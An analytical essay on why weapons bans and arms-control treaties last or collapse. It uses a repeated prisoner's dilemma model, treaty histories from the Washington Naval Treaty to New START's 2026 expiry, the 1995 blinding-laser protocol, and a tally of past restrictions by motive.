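The repeated prisoner's dilemma, a simple model from game theory, can illustrate when fear of retaliation is enough to make rivals keep a rule. The numbers here are invented. Two rivals decide every year whether to keep the rule or break it. If both keep it, each gets a reward, R, of 3 points that year. If both break it, each gets a punishment payoff, P, of 1. If only one breaks it, that side gets the temptation payoff, T, of 5, and the other gets less than 1.

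Governments usually care more about this year than about later ones. The weight on the future, d, measures how much next year counts compared with this year. If d is 0.6, 3 points next year are worth 1.8 points now, and 3 points the year after are worth 1.08. In *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), d is the probability that the interaction will continue. By that definition, a government that expects to be at war with its rival by next summer has a low d.

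Suppose that each side keeps the rule until the other breaks it, and then never keeps it again. Game theorists call this strategy "grim". A government can then compare two totals:

- Keeping the rule forever is worth R/(1 − d), which is 3/0.4, or 7.5.
- Breaking it is worth T this year and P in every later year, or T + dP/(1 − d). That is 5 + 1.5, or 6.5.

Keeping the rule is worth more, so restraint holds. In general, it holds if

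d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T at 5, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, and d is above it. If a new technology makes the weapon more useful and raises T to 9, the threshold rises to 6/8, or 0.75, and restraint fails, even though neither government has become less moral or less patient. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022) models two countries that agree on how far to cool the climate artificially, and uses the same kind of threshold to measure the agreement's stability. The lower the threshold, the more stable the agreement.

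The same model can include stigma. If a government loses s points of standing whenever it breaks the rule against another government that has kept it, its temptation falls from T to T − s.

| T | Stigma cost s | Value of keeping the rule | Value of breaking it | Threshold for d | Does restraint hold at d = 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 9 | 0 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 0.75 | No |
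| 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 9 | 1 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 0.71 | No |

When T is 9, a stigma penalty (s) of 3 is just enough to sustain the rule, because fear of retaliation also deters the violator. If the victim cannot retaliate, the violator gets T − s every year, and only stigma can restrain it. That requires T − s to be less than R, so with T at 9 the penalty must be more than 6, twice the earlier threshold. A moderate stigma might therefore protect a well-armed rival but not a village without gas masks.

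The model also shows why verification matters. Suppose T is 5 again, but the victim needs an extra year to notice the violation. The violator then gets 5 points twice before the punishment starts, for a total of 8.9, which is more than it would get by keeping the rule. Restraint also fails if a third country starts to arm and the reward for keeping the rule falls from 3 to 2, because keeping it is then worth only 5.

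Real governments are more forgiving than the grim strategy. They protest, negotiate and sometimes overlook a breach, so a mistake like the bombing of London need not end every agreement it affects. The model is also easy to misuse, because nobody can measure T in advance and an analyst can explain any collapse afterwards by saying that the temptation must have grown. It is more useful as a guide to what to look for when a treaty ends, such as new technology, new rivals, cheating or different leaders.

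### Nine treaties

| Treaty | What it limits or limited | Legal life |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Battleships and aircraft carriers of five naval powers | Signed 1922, expired 1936 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | American and Soviet missile defences | Signed 1972, ended 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Signed 1987, ended 2019 |
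| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) | Tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons | Signed 1990, Russia left in 2023 |
| New START | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | Signed 2010, expired 2026 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests in Antarctica | Signed 1959, still in force |
| Outer Space Treaty | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and any weapons or bases on the moon | Signed 1967, still in force |
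| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | The spread of nuclear weapons beyond five states | Signed 1968, still in force |
| Seabed Treaty | Weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor | Signed 1971, still in force |

### Battleships and tanks

The naval powers signed the Washington treaty largely to avoid an expensive arms race. It allowed Japan six tons of battleships for every ten the United States had. In return, the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) points out that this gave Japan a substantial advantage in its own region, so both governments could consider the deal a good one. The treaty had no inspectors, perhaps because, as Scharre and Lamberth suggest, the parties assumed they would notice if another party built a battleship.

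The main change was in Japan's leadership, where naval officers who resented the ratio gained influence in the early 1930s. Japan began to demand equality with the United States and Britain, and in December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that the treaty required. Maurer notes that Japan and Germany also cheated on naval limits between the wars, but Japan ended this treaty openly. The treaty had bound the major naval powers for almost fifteen years.

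The CFE treaty set equal weapons ceilings for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. States destroyed more than 50,000 weapons to comply. But the Warsaw Pact dissolved within a year of the signing, and several of its members later joined NATO, so the treaty's two sides no longer matched the actual alliances. In 1999, governments negotiated a new version with national ceilings, but NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended the old treaty in 2007 and left in 2023, and NATO members then suspended it too.

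A numerical ratio fits the balance of power when governments agree to it. When that balance shifts, at least one party starts to find the ratio unfair. A rule like "no gas" avoids this problem because it sets no quotas.

### Missile defence

The ABM Treaty is the usual example of a ban that governments adopted for strategic stability. Miller and Arbatov, in *Mad Momentum Redux?*, trace the treaty to a 1967 speech by US defence secretary Robert McNamara, who called the arms race futile and admitted that the United States would have built a smaller nuclear force if it had known more about Soviet plans.

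Richard Nixon was president by the time talks began, and he wanted missile defences. Maurer shows that Nixon's officials disagreed about them. Melvin Laird and David Packard, who ran the Defense Department, thought American electronics would eventually produce a far better system than the Soviet one. The secretary of state, William Rogers, and the head of the arms control agency, Gerard Smith, thought such defences would upset the balance between the two countries. Laird proposed a dozen defence sites. In August 1969 the Senate approved money for the first phase only after the vice president broke a tie. Laird and Packard then came to support a strict limit, because it would restrict the Soviet Union to the same small number of sites that Congress was willing to fund. The final treaty allowed each country two sites, later reduced to one.

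Maurer uses this history to distinguish three purposes of arms control. Some people want *disarmament*, because they think arms industries and the culture around them cause wars. Others want *stability*, because they think certain weapons cause wars by rewarding whoever strikes first. A third group blames aggressive countries for wars and seeks *advantage*, through agreements that leave those countries weaker than their rivals.

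In Maurer's account, the treaty lasted because it offered something to all three groups, though not at the same time. Supporters of stability got an immediate limit, which they regarded as permanent. Those who wanted an advantage could keep a base, continue research and withdraw if the country's "supreme interests" required it. They treated the treaty as a way to hold the Soviet Union back until American technology was ready. In the 1980s, supporters of disarmament backed the treaty too, because they thought neither side would make deep cuts in its missiles if the other could shoot down the rest.

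The treaty survived two serious challenges. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to build space-based defences and argued that the treaty allowed more testing than most people thought, but the technology was not ready. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia and admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty. The United States protested the violation but did not withdraw from the treaty.

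By the late 1990s many Americans thought that missile defence had become practical, and they worried that North Korea and other small states were building missiles. President Clinton asked Russia to amend the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Russia refused. His successor, George W. Bush, announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw, because of these changes in technology and threats far more than any cheating.

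Maurer concludes that agreements will probably last longest if they serve several purposes and can adapt to new conditions. His conclusion is plausible, but he tests it in detail on only one treaty. That treaty might have lasted just as long with fewer supporters, because nobody had a missile defence worth deploying until about the time it ended. It is also a less pure case of mutual security than people often assume, since his evidence shows that some of the Americans who helped create it hoped for superiority.

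Scholars disagree about how much safer the ABM Treaty made either side. In *Some Thoughts on the Logic of Strategic Arms Control* (Dunn, Baklitskiy and Zhao, 2021), Dunn judges that it prevented a race between missiles and missile defences for three decades. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the Soviet Union built most of the missiles that could destroy American missile silos after it had signed the treaty. Both claims can be true, because the treaty limited defences and not missiles. In the same decade, both countries put several warheads on each missile, which, as Dunn writes, raised the number of warheads without giving either side much of an advantage. Both countries might well have been safer without multiple-warhead missiles, but their armed forces wanted them and a ban would have been hard to verify, so a shared interest in restraint was not enough to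 produce one.

The end of the treaty did not immediately start an arms race either. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), Dodge points out that Washington and Moscow went on to sign an agreement in 2002 to reduce their long-range nuclear forces. If Dunn is right that unlimited American defences have encouraged Russia and China to seek new ways past them, the reaction came later. In 2019 Russia began deploying the Avangard, a nuclear weapon that glides towards its target at very high speed.

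### Missiles in Europe and Asia

Under the INF treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. By 2018 American officials had joined the Russians in complaining that the treaty left other countries free to build the missiles it banned. China had many missiles of a type that the treaty barred the United States from deploying on land.

Each government also accused the other of cheating. Washington said Russia had deployed a forbidden cruise missile, while Moscow said the launchers at American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland could fire cruise missiles as well as interceptors. Trachtenberg blames the Russian violation for the treaty's end. He held a senior Pentagon post when Washington announced that it would leave, so he is defending a decision he was close to. Miller and Arbatov give more weight to China's missiles and those of Russia's neighbours,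 and argue that the accusations mattered more because of those missiles.

These explanations are compatible. A government that sees its neighbours building a missile has more reason to build one secretly. Detection had also become harder by then. The treaty's inspections had stopped in 2001, and Washington did not publicly accuse Russia until 2014. In the model, both a lower reward for restraint and slower detection make cheating worthwhile.

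### New START and what followed it

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Both met the treaty's limits by the February 2018 deadline, although Russia had reservations about how the United States had done so. In 2021 they extended the treaty by five years, the only extension it permitted. In February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would stay within the limits.

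The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Mamrov's *Гатилов* (2026), published by the Russian state news site Vesti, reports that Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Putin's offer was the kind of reciprocal arrangement Schelling described in 1960. Without inspections, however, neither country could have been sure that the other was complying.

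When New START expired, no agreement limited the two largest nuclear arsenals for the first time in decades. A few days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said that the United States was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads, but had confirmed that it was ready to load spare warheads onto its missiles and convert some bombers back to nuclear use. By September the Kremlin was complaining that talks on a replacement should already have started (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

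On 19 November 2026, Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. They agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that it had no timetable and that Putin said it would not force anyone to comply.

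China's growing arsenal is now the main obstacle to a simple replacement. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts it at more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. China has little reason to accept a limit while it is so far behind, and the United States is reluctant to accept one that excludes China. Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. Xi gave one hopeful sign by not repeating China's usual demand that the other two countries make deep cuts before it negotiates.

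New rivals contributed most to the end of New START, but the other changes also contributed. Russia had stopped cooperating with verification, and Russian and American leaders did not negotiate a successor in time. Miller and Arbatov add that the treaty did not address newer weapons, including accurate conventional missiles that can threaten nuclear forces.

### The treaties that survived

Stigma does not easily explain the bans in the table that have survived, and a prohibition can evidently last for generations without much of it. Few people would think less of a government for holding military exercises in Antarctica, yet the ban on them is older than any of the nuclear treaties that have ended.

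The Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed treaties also have clearer lines than most arms agreements. It is easier to tell whether a weapon is in Antarctica than whether a radar is too powerful for its permitted purpose. But Scharre and Lamberth observe that bans on taking war into new places have succeeded only where the line was clear and the weapons had little military value. A navy, for example, has little reason to fix a missile to the seabed when it could put one on a submarine that moves and hides. In the model, if T is 3.2 and R is 3, restraint holds whenever d is above 0.09. Even governments that care little about the future would keep such a rule, so its survival is weak evidence that reciprocity works.

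The Outer Space Treaty may face a harder test. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which would break the treaty if Russia put it in orbit. Russia denied this, but vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

The NPT is better evidence for mutual security, because many countries could benefit from nuclear weapons. A country that gives them up gains if its neighbours do too. If it changes its mind, its neighbours can respond, and international inspectors give them some warning. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, although India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

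The bargain is unequal, however. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament, a promise that Miller and Arbatov say they have broken. Some members also stay non-nuclear because the United States protects them or would punish them if they built a bomb. The power of its strongest members, as well as reciprocity between neighbours, has therefore helped the treaty last.

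Comparing lifespans also has a drawback, because some treaties were never written as permanent rules. New START had an expiry date from the beginning, and the Washington treaty let any party end it from 1936. Both lasted about as long as their texts required.

### Does arms control only follow good relations?

Sceptics think that mutual-security agreements are more a result of peace than a cause of it. The strategist Colin Gray often said that arms control works best when countries need it least. The United States could easily agree on missile limits with Britain or France, but it doesn't need them. It has reason to limit Russian and Chinese missiles, but Russia and China are the governments least likely to agree or comply. Trachtenberg argues that both want to overturn the existing international order and so do not share the American interest in stability.

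Dodge makes a similar case using a century of examples. She argues that governments arm themselves to achieve political goals, and that American restraint does not change those goals. After the Cold War, the United States stopped nuclear testing and delayed modernising its arsenal, but China later began a major nuclear build-up. In a foreword to her study, Keith Payne adds that the United States is slow to respond to violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If so, violators are punished late or not at all, and mutual security relies on that punishment.

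Dodge's strongest evidence is against the idea that negotiating makes enemies friendlier. Schelling assumed that the two sides would go on distrusting each other, so his argument depends instead on whether hostile governments can still find limits that suit them both. The historical evidence is mixed, and good relations seem to matter more for signing a treaty than for keeping one. Washington and Moscow signed the treaties of 1972, 1987 and 2010 when relations were improving, as Gray would have predicted. But they observed the ABM treaty's main limits through the tense early 1980s, and they finished the New START reductions four years after Russia annexed Crimea.

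Good relations can even hinder arms control. Miller and Arbatov argue that in the 1990s governments came to think that friendship had made it unnecessary. Governments made little progress after 1997, and when relations deteriorated, the old treaties no longer fitted the weapons or the countries involved. Friendliness between leaders does not guarantee limits either. In Shenzhen, Trump called Putin "my friend" and Xi praised the state of relations with Washington, but they left without agreeing to limit any warheads.

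## The case that usefulness decides, and the ban on blinding lasers

The treaties on Antarctica and the seabed have lasted, but they mostly forbid things that armed forces had little reason to do. Some writers suspect the same of nearly every ban that works. They think governments give up the weapons they can spare, then cite humanity or stability because it sounds better.

M. W. Royse argued in a 1928 work on the laws of bombing that governments restricted a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) quotes this passage in her study of weapons bans. Royse was thinking of the Hague peace conferences, where delegates kept high-explosive shells, mines and torpedoes but condemned what he called "perfectly useless free balloons".

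The history of the balloon ban supports him. In 1899 delegates at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. When they renewed the ban in 1907, aircraft were improving quickly. France, Germany, Japan and Russia had joined the first ban but did not ratify the second (Watts, 2015, *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*).

### Two lists of what makes a weapon easy to ban

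Watts, an American military lawyer, and Crootof each studied attempted bans on weapons from crossbows to cluster bombs to find what the successful ones had in common. Watts came up with six criteria and Crootof with eight.

| A ban is more likely to succeed if... | Watts's criterion | Crootof's trait |
|---|---|---|
| the weapon is not very effective | Effectiveness | Ineffective weapons |
| armies can do the same job another way | Part of effectiveness | Other means exist |
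| armies have not yet adopted the weapon | Deployment | Not listed |
| its wounds are needlessly cruel or hard to treat | Medical compatibility | Superfluous injury |
| it would not upset the balance of power | Disruptiveness | Not listed |
| the public finds it repellent | Notoriety | Public concern |
| the weapon is new (the record is mixed) | Novelty | Not listed |
| nobody can confine its effects to soldiers | Not listed | Indiscriminate weapons |
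| an earlier rule covers it or something similar | Not listed | Prior regulation |
| the wording is clear and narrow | Not listed | Clear, narrow prohibition |
| enough important states want the ban | Not listed | State commitment |

Watts considers effectiveness the most important of his criteria. A weapon may be effective because it reaches enemies that other weapons cannot, or because it can win a war almost by itself. Flamethrowers and other incendiary weapons are effective in the first way, since burning fuel gets into bunkers that bullets do not. Campaigners have tried hard to outlaw them, and most people would consider burning an inhumane way to die. But governments agreed only to restrict their use near civilians, and using them against soldiers is still legal.

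Crootof finds that most failed bans covered weapons that were extremely effective and had no substitute at the time, though she does not rank her eight traits. Scharre and Lamberth compare the two lists and conclude that both writers treat effectiveness as arguably the most important factor.

Stigma is only a minor factor on both lists. Crootof calls public concern "far from decisive", because decades of campaigning had not produced a ban on nuclear weapons. (Most governments adopted one in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.) Watts, who gives campaigners more credit, thinks patient lobbying can make even an effective and widely used weapon easier to restrict, as it did with landmines.

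Both writers drew their criteria from the same bans they are supposed to explain, so the good fit is not surprising. Crootof's last trait, commitment from enough states, is also close to a description of success. She counts a ban as successful only if governments both enact and obey it, but the features that persuade governments to sign a ban may not be the ones that make it last fifty years.

They also disagree about gas. Watts thinks chemical weapons never offered enough military advantage to count as effective. Crootof writes that they "have proven their utility in many situations", and treats the ban on them as an exception to the general rule. Usefulness is hard to measure if two lawyers can study the same century of gas warfare and disagree about whether gas works. Someone defending the usefulness view could then call a weapon useless just because armies gave it up, but that would make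 the view true by definition.

### The selection problem

If the usefulness view is even partly right, comparing the lifespans of different bans can be very misleading. Suppose that a ban on a weak weapon has a 90 percent chance of lasting fifty years, that a ban on a useful weapon has a 20 percent chance, and that the reason for the ban makes no difference at all. Suppose also that campaigners mostly succeed against weak weapons, while rivals mostly sign security treaties about weapons they fear. With 100 invented bans of each type, the results look like this:

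| Reason for the ban | Bans on weak weapons | Bans on useful weapons | Expected to last fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stigma | 90 | 10 | 81 + 2 = 83 |
| Mutual security | 20 | 80 | 18 + 16 = 34 |

A researcher who counted the surviving bans would conclude that stigma more than doubles a ban's chances of lasting, although in this example it has no effect. The long life of bans on stigmatised weapons is evidence for stigma only if those weapons were about as useful as the ones in the other group. A researcher should therefore compare bans on equally useful weapons, but there are few bans to compare and no agreed scale of usefulness.

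Selection also happens within a single treaty. Negotiators can ban the part of a technology that armies want least and allow the rest, as they did with lasers.

### The campaign against blinding lasers

Armies became interested in lasers in the 1960s. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) reports that about thirty countries looked into military uses over the following decades. A laser needs power but no ammunition, and its beam is silent and travels at the speed of light. Armies use lasers for tasks such as measuring distances and guiding bombs, but a beam can also destroy the optical sensors on a tank or the eyes of its crew.

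In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare it illegal to use laser weapons against people. Doswald-Beck (1996), then a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. Sweden tried again at the United Nations in 1988 and failed. An American legal memorandum, which the ICRC has reproduced, cited this history as a sign that any such rule lacked international support. The ICRC later led the campaign for a ban.

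Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of experts. Opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed, so experts at one of the meetings compared blindness with other battlefield injuries. Many officials also found it hard to accept limits on what an army could do to enemy soldiers in battle, although they readily agreed that it should protect civilians.

In September 1994 the ICRC published a brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?* Its cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The campaigners were in effect using the stigma of gas, a familiar weapon, to stigmatize blinding lasers, which hardly anybody had seen.

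The ICRC wanted governments to add a protocol on lasers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate sets of rules for different weapons. By January 1995, 25 countries supported the idea. France and Britain worried that soldiers using ordinary rangefinders might be accused of blinding people on purpose. Only the United States opposed any protocol. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties for legitimate lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*.

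That spring two portable laser weapons were close to production and sale. Norinco, a Chinese arms company, offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia and advertised its power to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy a laser mounted on an M16 rifle. Its official purpose was to detect and jam optical equipment, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these weapons helped the campaign, because ministries could no longer treat the problem as distant.

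In May 1995 the campaign group Human Rights Watch published a report on American laser programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the secretary of defense, William Perry, in support of a ban. On 1 September Perry announced that his department prohibited the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently, and that it supported negotiations. Governments adopted the protocol in Vienna on 13 October. The conference was mainly about landmines, and the chairman of the laser talks had set aside only four half-day sessions for lasers.

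### What the protocol forbids and what it allows

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans parties from using laser weapons "specifically designed, as their sole combat function or as one of their ...", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses or contact lenses. Parties also may not transfer these weapons to anyone, and they must take feasible precautions, such as training, to avoid blinding people with other lasers. Blinding someone as a side effect of legitimate laser use is not a breach, even if the user was aiming at optical equipment.

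The ICRC wanted to forbid blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the device, but several governments would accept only a ban on a particular type of weapon. Under the final wording, a soldier who deliberately blinds someone with a laser rangefinder has probably not broken Article 1, because rangefinders are not designed to blind people. The draft of January 1995 included an optional ban on producing blinding weapons, but the final Article 1 bans only their use and transfer.

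The word "permanent" leaves room for dazzlers, which blind people temporarily. American troops in Iraq used them in 2006 on drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints. The word "unenhanced" leaves another gap, as Vice's *How the US Quietly Field Tests Blinding Laser Weapons* points out. A soldier looking through binoculars or a telescopic sight has enhanced vision, and Norinco had recommended its device especially against people aiming through optical instruments.

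Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* points out the anomaly that a laser may legally burn a soldier to death but may not be designed to blind him. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, calls this distinction "morally bizarre" but thinks it is easy to explain, because governments could give up permanent blinding and still achieve much the same military results with other lasers.

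The protocol had 111 parties in March 2025, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025), up from 104 ten years earlier. The parties include the United States, Russia and China. Iran, North Korea and Syria have not joined even the parent convention. The ICRC considers the ban part of customary law, which would bind those three states anyway.

Crootof found no recorded violations of the ban by 2015 and suggested that it might be the most successful weapons ban of all time. Governments have since complained about several incidents that came close to violating it. In 2018 the United States said that lasers from the area of a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two American airmen, which China denied. In 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese ship of temporarily blinding some of its crew. In 2025 Britain said that a Russian ship,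 the Yantar, had pointed lasers at the pilots of a surveillance aircraft. None of the three governments reported permanent blindness, and a dazzler could have caused the injuries they described.

The protocol's good record results partly from its narrow wording. If a laser weapon blinded a soldier, his government could prove a violation only by showing that the weapon's designers meant it to blind people permanently, and the protocol has no inspectors who could find out.

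### Three explanations for the same success

Supporters of the stigma view can point to how quickly the United States changed its mind. Lasers did not become less useful between January and September 1995, but political pressure for a ban grew considerably. Rosert and Sauer add that the ban on blinding lasers is the only contemporary weapons ban based on the principle of unnecessary suffering. It protects soldiers, whom the enemy may legally shoot, so military convenience does not obviously explain it. But the campaign was less concerted than the one against landmines, and the ICRC relied more on expert evidence than on public shaming. If stigma were the main cause, we might expect the most successful ban to have had a louder campaign.

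The mutual-security view also fits, because any army's soldiers could be blinded. The ICRC's experts had warned that small laser weapons would spread quickly, and Norinco's sales effort suggested that they were right. American planners therefore had reason to expect that their own troops would soon face such weapons. Rosert and Sauer also mention that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1989 to refrain from dangerous military activities, including the use of blinding lasers. But no one has shown that fear of retaliation has kept any particular army from using a blinding laser since 1995.

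For the usefulness view, the most revealing document is Perry's announcement, which is mostly about the lasers he intended to keep and called "absolutely vital". Watts observes that a blinding laser needs a clear line of sight, so it can hit almost no one a soldier could not already hit with another direct-fire weapon. He suggests governments may have decided the weapon was not worth the suffering it would cause. This is a plausible guess, but he cites no records of governments reasoning this way. The US Army had been planning to buy a weapon with this capability, so at least some officers thought it was worth having. Perhaps the Pentagon's review in the summer of 1995 changed their minds.

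All three views predict that this ban would succeed, so its success is not evidence for one over the others. The timing counts slightly against a purely military explanation, but the Chinese device and the pressure from Congress came within months of each other. The timing also explains only why Washington accepted the ban. Why the ban has lasted is harder to explain, because there is no clear record since 1995 of a war in which a party had a blinding laser ready and a good reason to use it. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presents the laser ban as a model for banning autonomous weapons, but states have had very little temptation to break the laser ban.

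The moral argument for the ban may also weaken over time. The ICRC argued that soldiers blinded by lasers could not recover and that no artificial device could replace sight. Another Just Security article disputes this, citing rapid progress in the treatment of blindness. If doctors learn to repair laser injuries, a government that wants the weapon could argue that the rule has lost its purpose.

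### How shame can make a weapon less useful

Supporters of the stigma view reply that gas has kept some military value, such as in caves and trenches, but most armies still avoid it. Watts would probably answer that armies had better weapons. He points out that gas takes time to work and can blow back onto the troops who release it, while incendiaries can reach the same enemies. This answer fits the Pacific war fairly well, because American troops used flamethrowers to burn Japanese soldiers out of caves. It fits less well where an attacker lacked good alternatives and still did not use gas, but historians would have to find those cases one by one.

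Another reply is that a weapon's usefulness depends partly on the ban itself, because armies neglect weapons they expect to be forbidden, as the Americans did with gas before the Second World War. Crootof accepts part of this argument, writing that a clear ban discourages governments from investing in related weapons.

Shame can affect producers outside a treaty too. CSIS's *Do weapons prohibitions work?* gives the example of Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives. In 2016 Textron announced that it would stop making them, although the United States had never joined the 2008 ban. Argentina, another country outside the treaty, also stopped production. But it is difficult to prove that such treaties strengthen norms, as the article says, and a company may simply be responding to a lack of orders.

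Something similar may have happened with blinding lasers. The Pentagon cancelled its programme in 1995, and nobody knows what another thirty years of work would have produced. When Watts judged in 2015 that the weapon offered little advantage, the ban had been discouraging its development for twenty years.

This makes it harder to treat usefulness as a separate cause, but it does not show that stigma was the real cause. Weapons of little military use attract stigma, which then keeps them from becoming more useful. After a few decades, an outside observer cannot tell the two explanations apart.

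### What a fair test would need

A fair test needs a weapon that people considered shameful before it became more useful for reasons unrelated to the ban, such as a new enemy appearing or a substitute no longer working. Researchers would have to estimate the weapon's usefulness from war plans, budgets and battlefield results before looking at which governments kept the ban.

The three views would then lead to different predictions. If usefulness decides, the states that need the weapon most should leave the ban soon after the need appears. If stigma is strong enough, most of them should stay, even when their generals ask for the weapon. If mutual security matters most, states should leave if their rivals have the weapon and stay if their rivals still abstain.

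The balloon ban fails this test because it was temporary from the start and only eight years old in 1907, so a stigma had little time to develop. The ban on anti-personnel landmines comes much closer to passing, since about 160 states had renounced the mines before some of those states began to fear a land war.

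## What a count of past restrictions shows

A few well-chosen examples can make any of the three views look right, so a count should include as many cases as possible. Scharre and Lamberth's study has a table of 44 attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. The table lists each attempt's type of rule, its motive and whether it succeeded, meaning that it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used. They do not compare the motives, but their table makes a rough comparison possible.

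### Sorting by motive

Most of the motives in the table are either humanitarian (avoiding unnecessary suffering and reducing civilian casualties) or strategic (maintaining strategic stability and limiting arms races). Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* divides the aims of arms control in the same way and calls them "different, but not incompatible". The humanitarian motives are the table's closest match to stigma, though they are not quite the same thing.

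Three of the ancient Indian rules have no known outcome, which leaves 41 cases.

| Motive | Restrictions | Failed, short-lived or ended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Stability or arms racing | 14 | 4, or 5 with New START | 29%, or 36% |
| Both | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Keeping political control | 4 | 2 | 50% |

The two main groups have nearly equal results. The result for stability depends partly on New START, which is counted in the same row as earlier agreements on long-range nuclear weapons, going back to 1972. Scharre and Lamberth coded that row as a success in 2022, when New START was still in force. The treaty has since expired, and in September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiating a replacement would take a long time (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Counting the row as ended therefore seems fair, but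 one case in 14 is not enough to show that either motive works better.

The two groups also fail at similar rates under a stricter count. Scharre and Lamberth describe some restrictions as mixed, partly successful, threatened or overtaken by technology. If these count as failures too, the humanitarian total rises to 9 of 20 and the stability total to 6 of 14, or 7 with New START.

The three restrictions with both motives are the limits on nuclear testing, the ban on biological weapons and the ban on using the environment as a weapon. All three have survived, but this is weak evidence that having both motives makes a restriction last longer. If each had a 30 percent chance of failing, all three would still survive about a third of the time.

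### Soldiers and civilians

There is a much larger difference within the humanitarian group. Twelve of its restrictions were meant at least partly to spare combatants needless suffering, and only one of those failed. The other eight were meant only to protect civilians, and five of them failed.

| Aim | Failed or short-lived | At least partly successful |
|---|---|---|
| Sparing combatants needless suffering | Gas shells (1899) | Poisoned bullets (1675), explosive bullets (1868), expanding bullets (1899), poison (1899 and 1907), weapons causing superfluous injury (1899 and 1907), saw-backed bayonets (First World War), gas and germ warfare (1925), fragments that X-rays cannot detect (1980), exports for chemical and biological weapons (1985), chemical weapons (1993), blinding lasers (1995) |
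| Protecting civilians only | Bombs from balloons (1899 and 1907), bombing undefended cities (1907), a complete ban on submarines (1921–22), rules for submarine attacks (1907, 1930 and 1936), rules for landmines (1980) | Incendiary weapons (1980), landmines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) |

The failure rate is 8 percent in the first group and 63 percent in the second, civilian group. If six failures fell at random among the twenty restrictions, a split this favourable to the first group would happen only about 2 percent of the time. That figure overstates the strength of the result, because anyone who divides twenty cases in enough ways will eventually find a striking pattern. Still, the gap remains after some obvious changes to the count. Excluding the proposed submarine ban, which never came into force, leaves four failures in seven in the civilian group. The 1985 and 1993 restrictions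 were also meant to protect civilians, and moving them to the civilian group gives one failure in ten in the first group and five in ten in the civilian group.

Shame alone does not explain this gap very well. Most people would probably think it worse to bomb a town than to shoot a soldier with an expanding bullet, so if shame were enough, the rules protecting civilians should have lasted at least as long. Price could reply that stigma attaches to a weapon and not to a particular use of it, but then the form of the rule matters as well as how strongly people feel.

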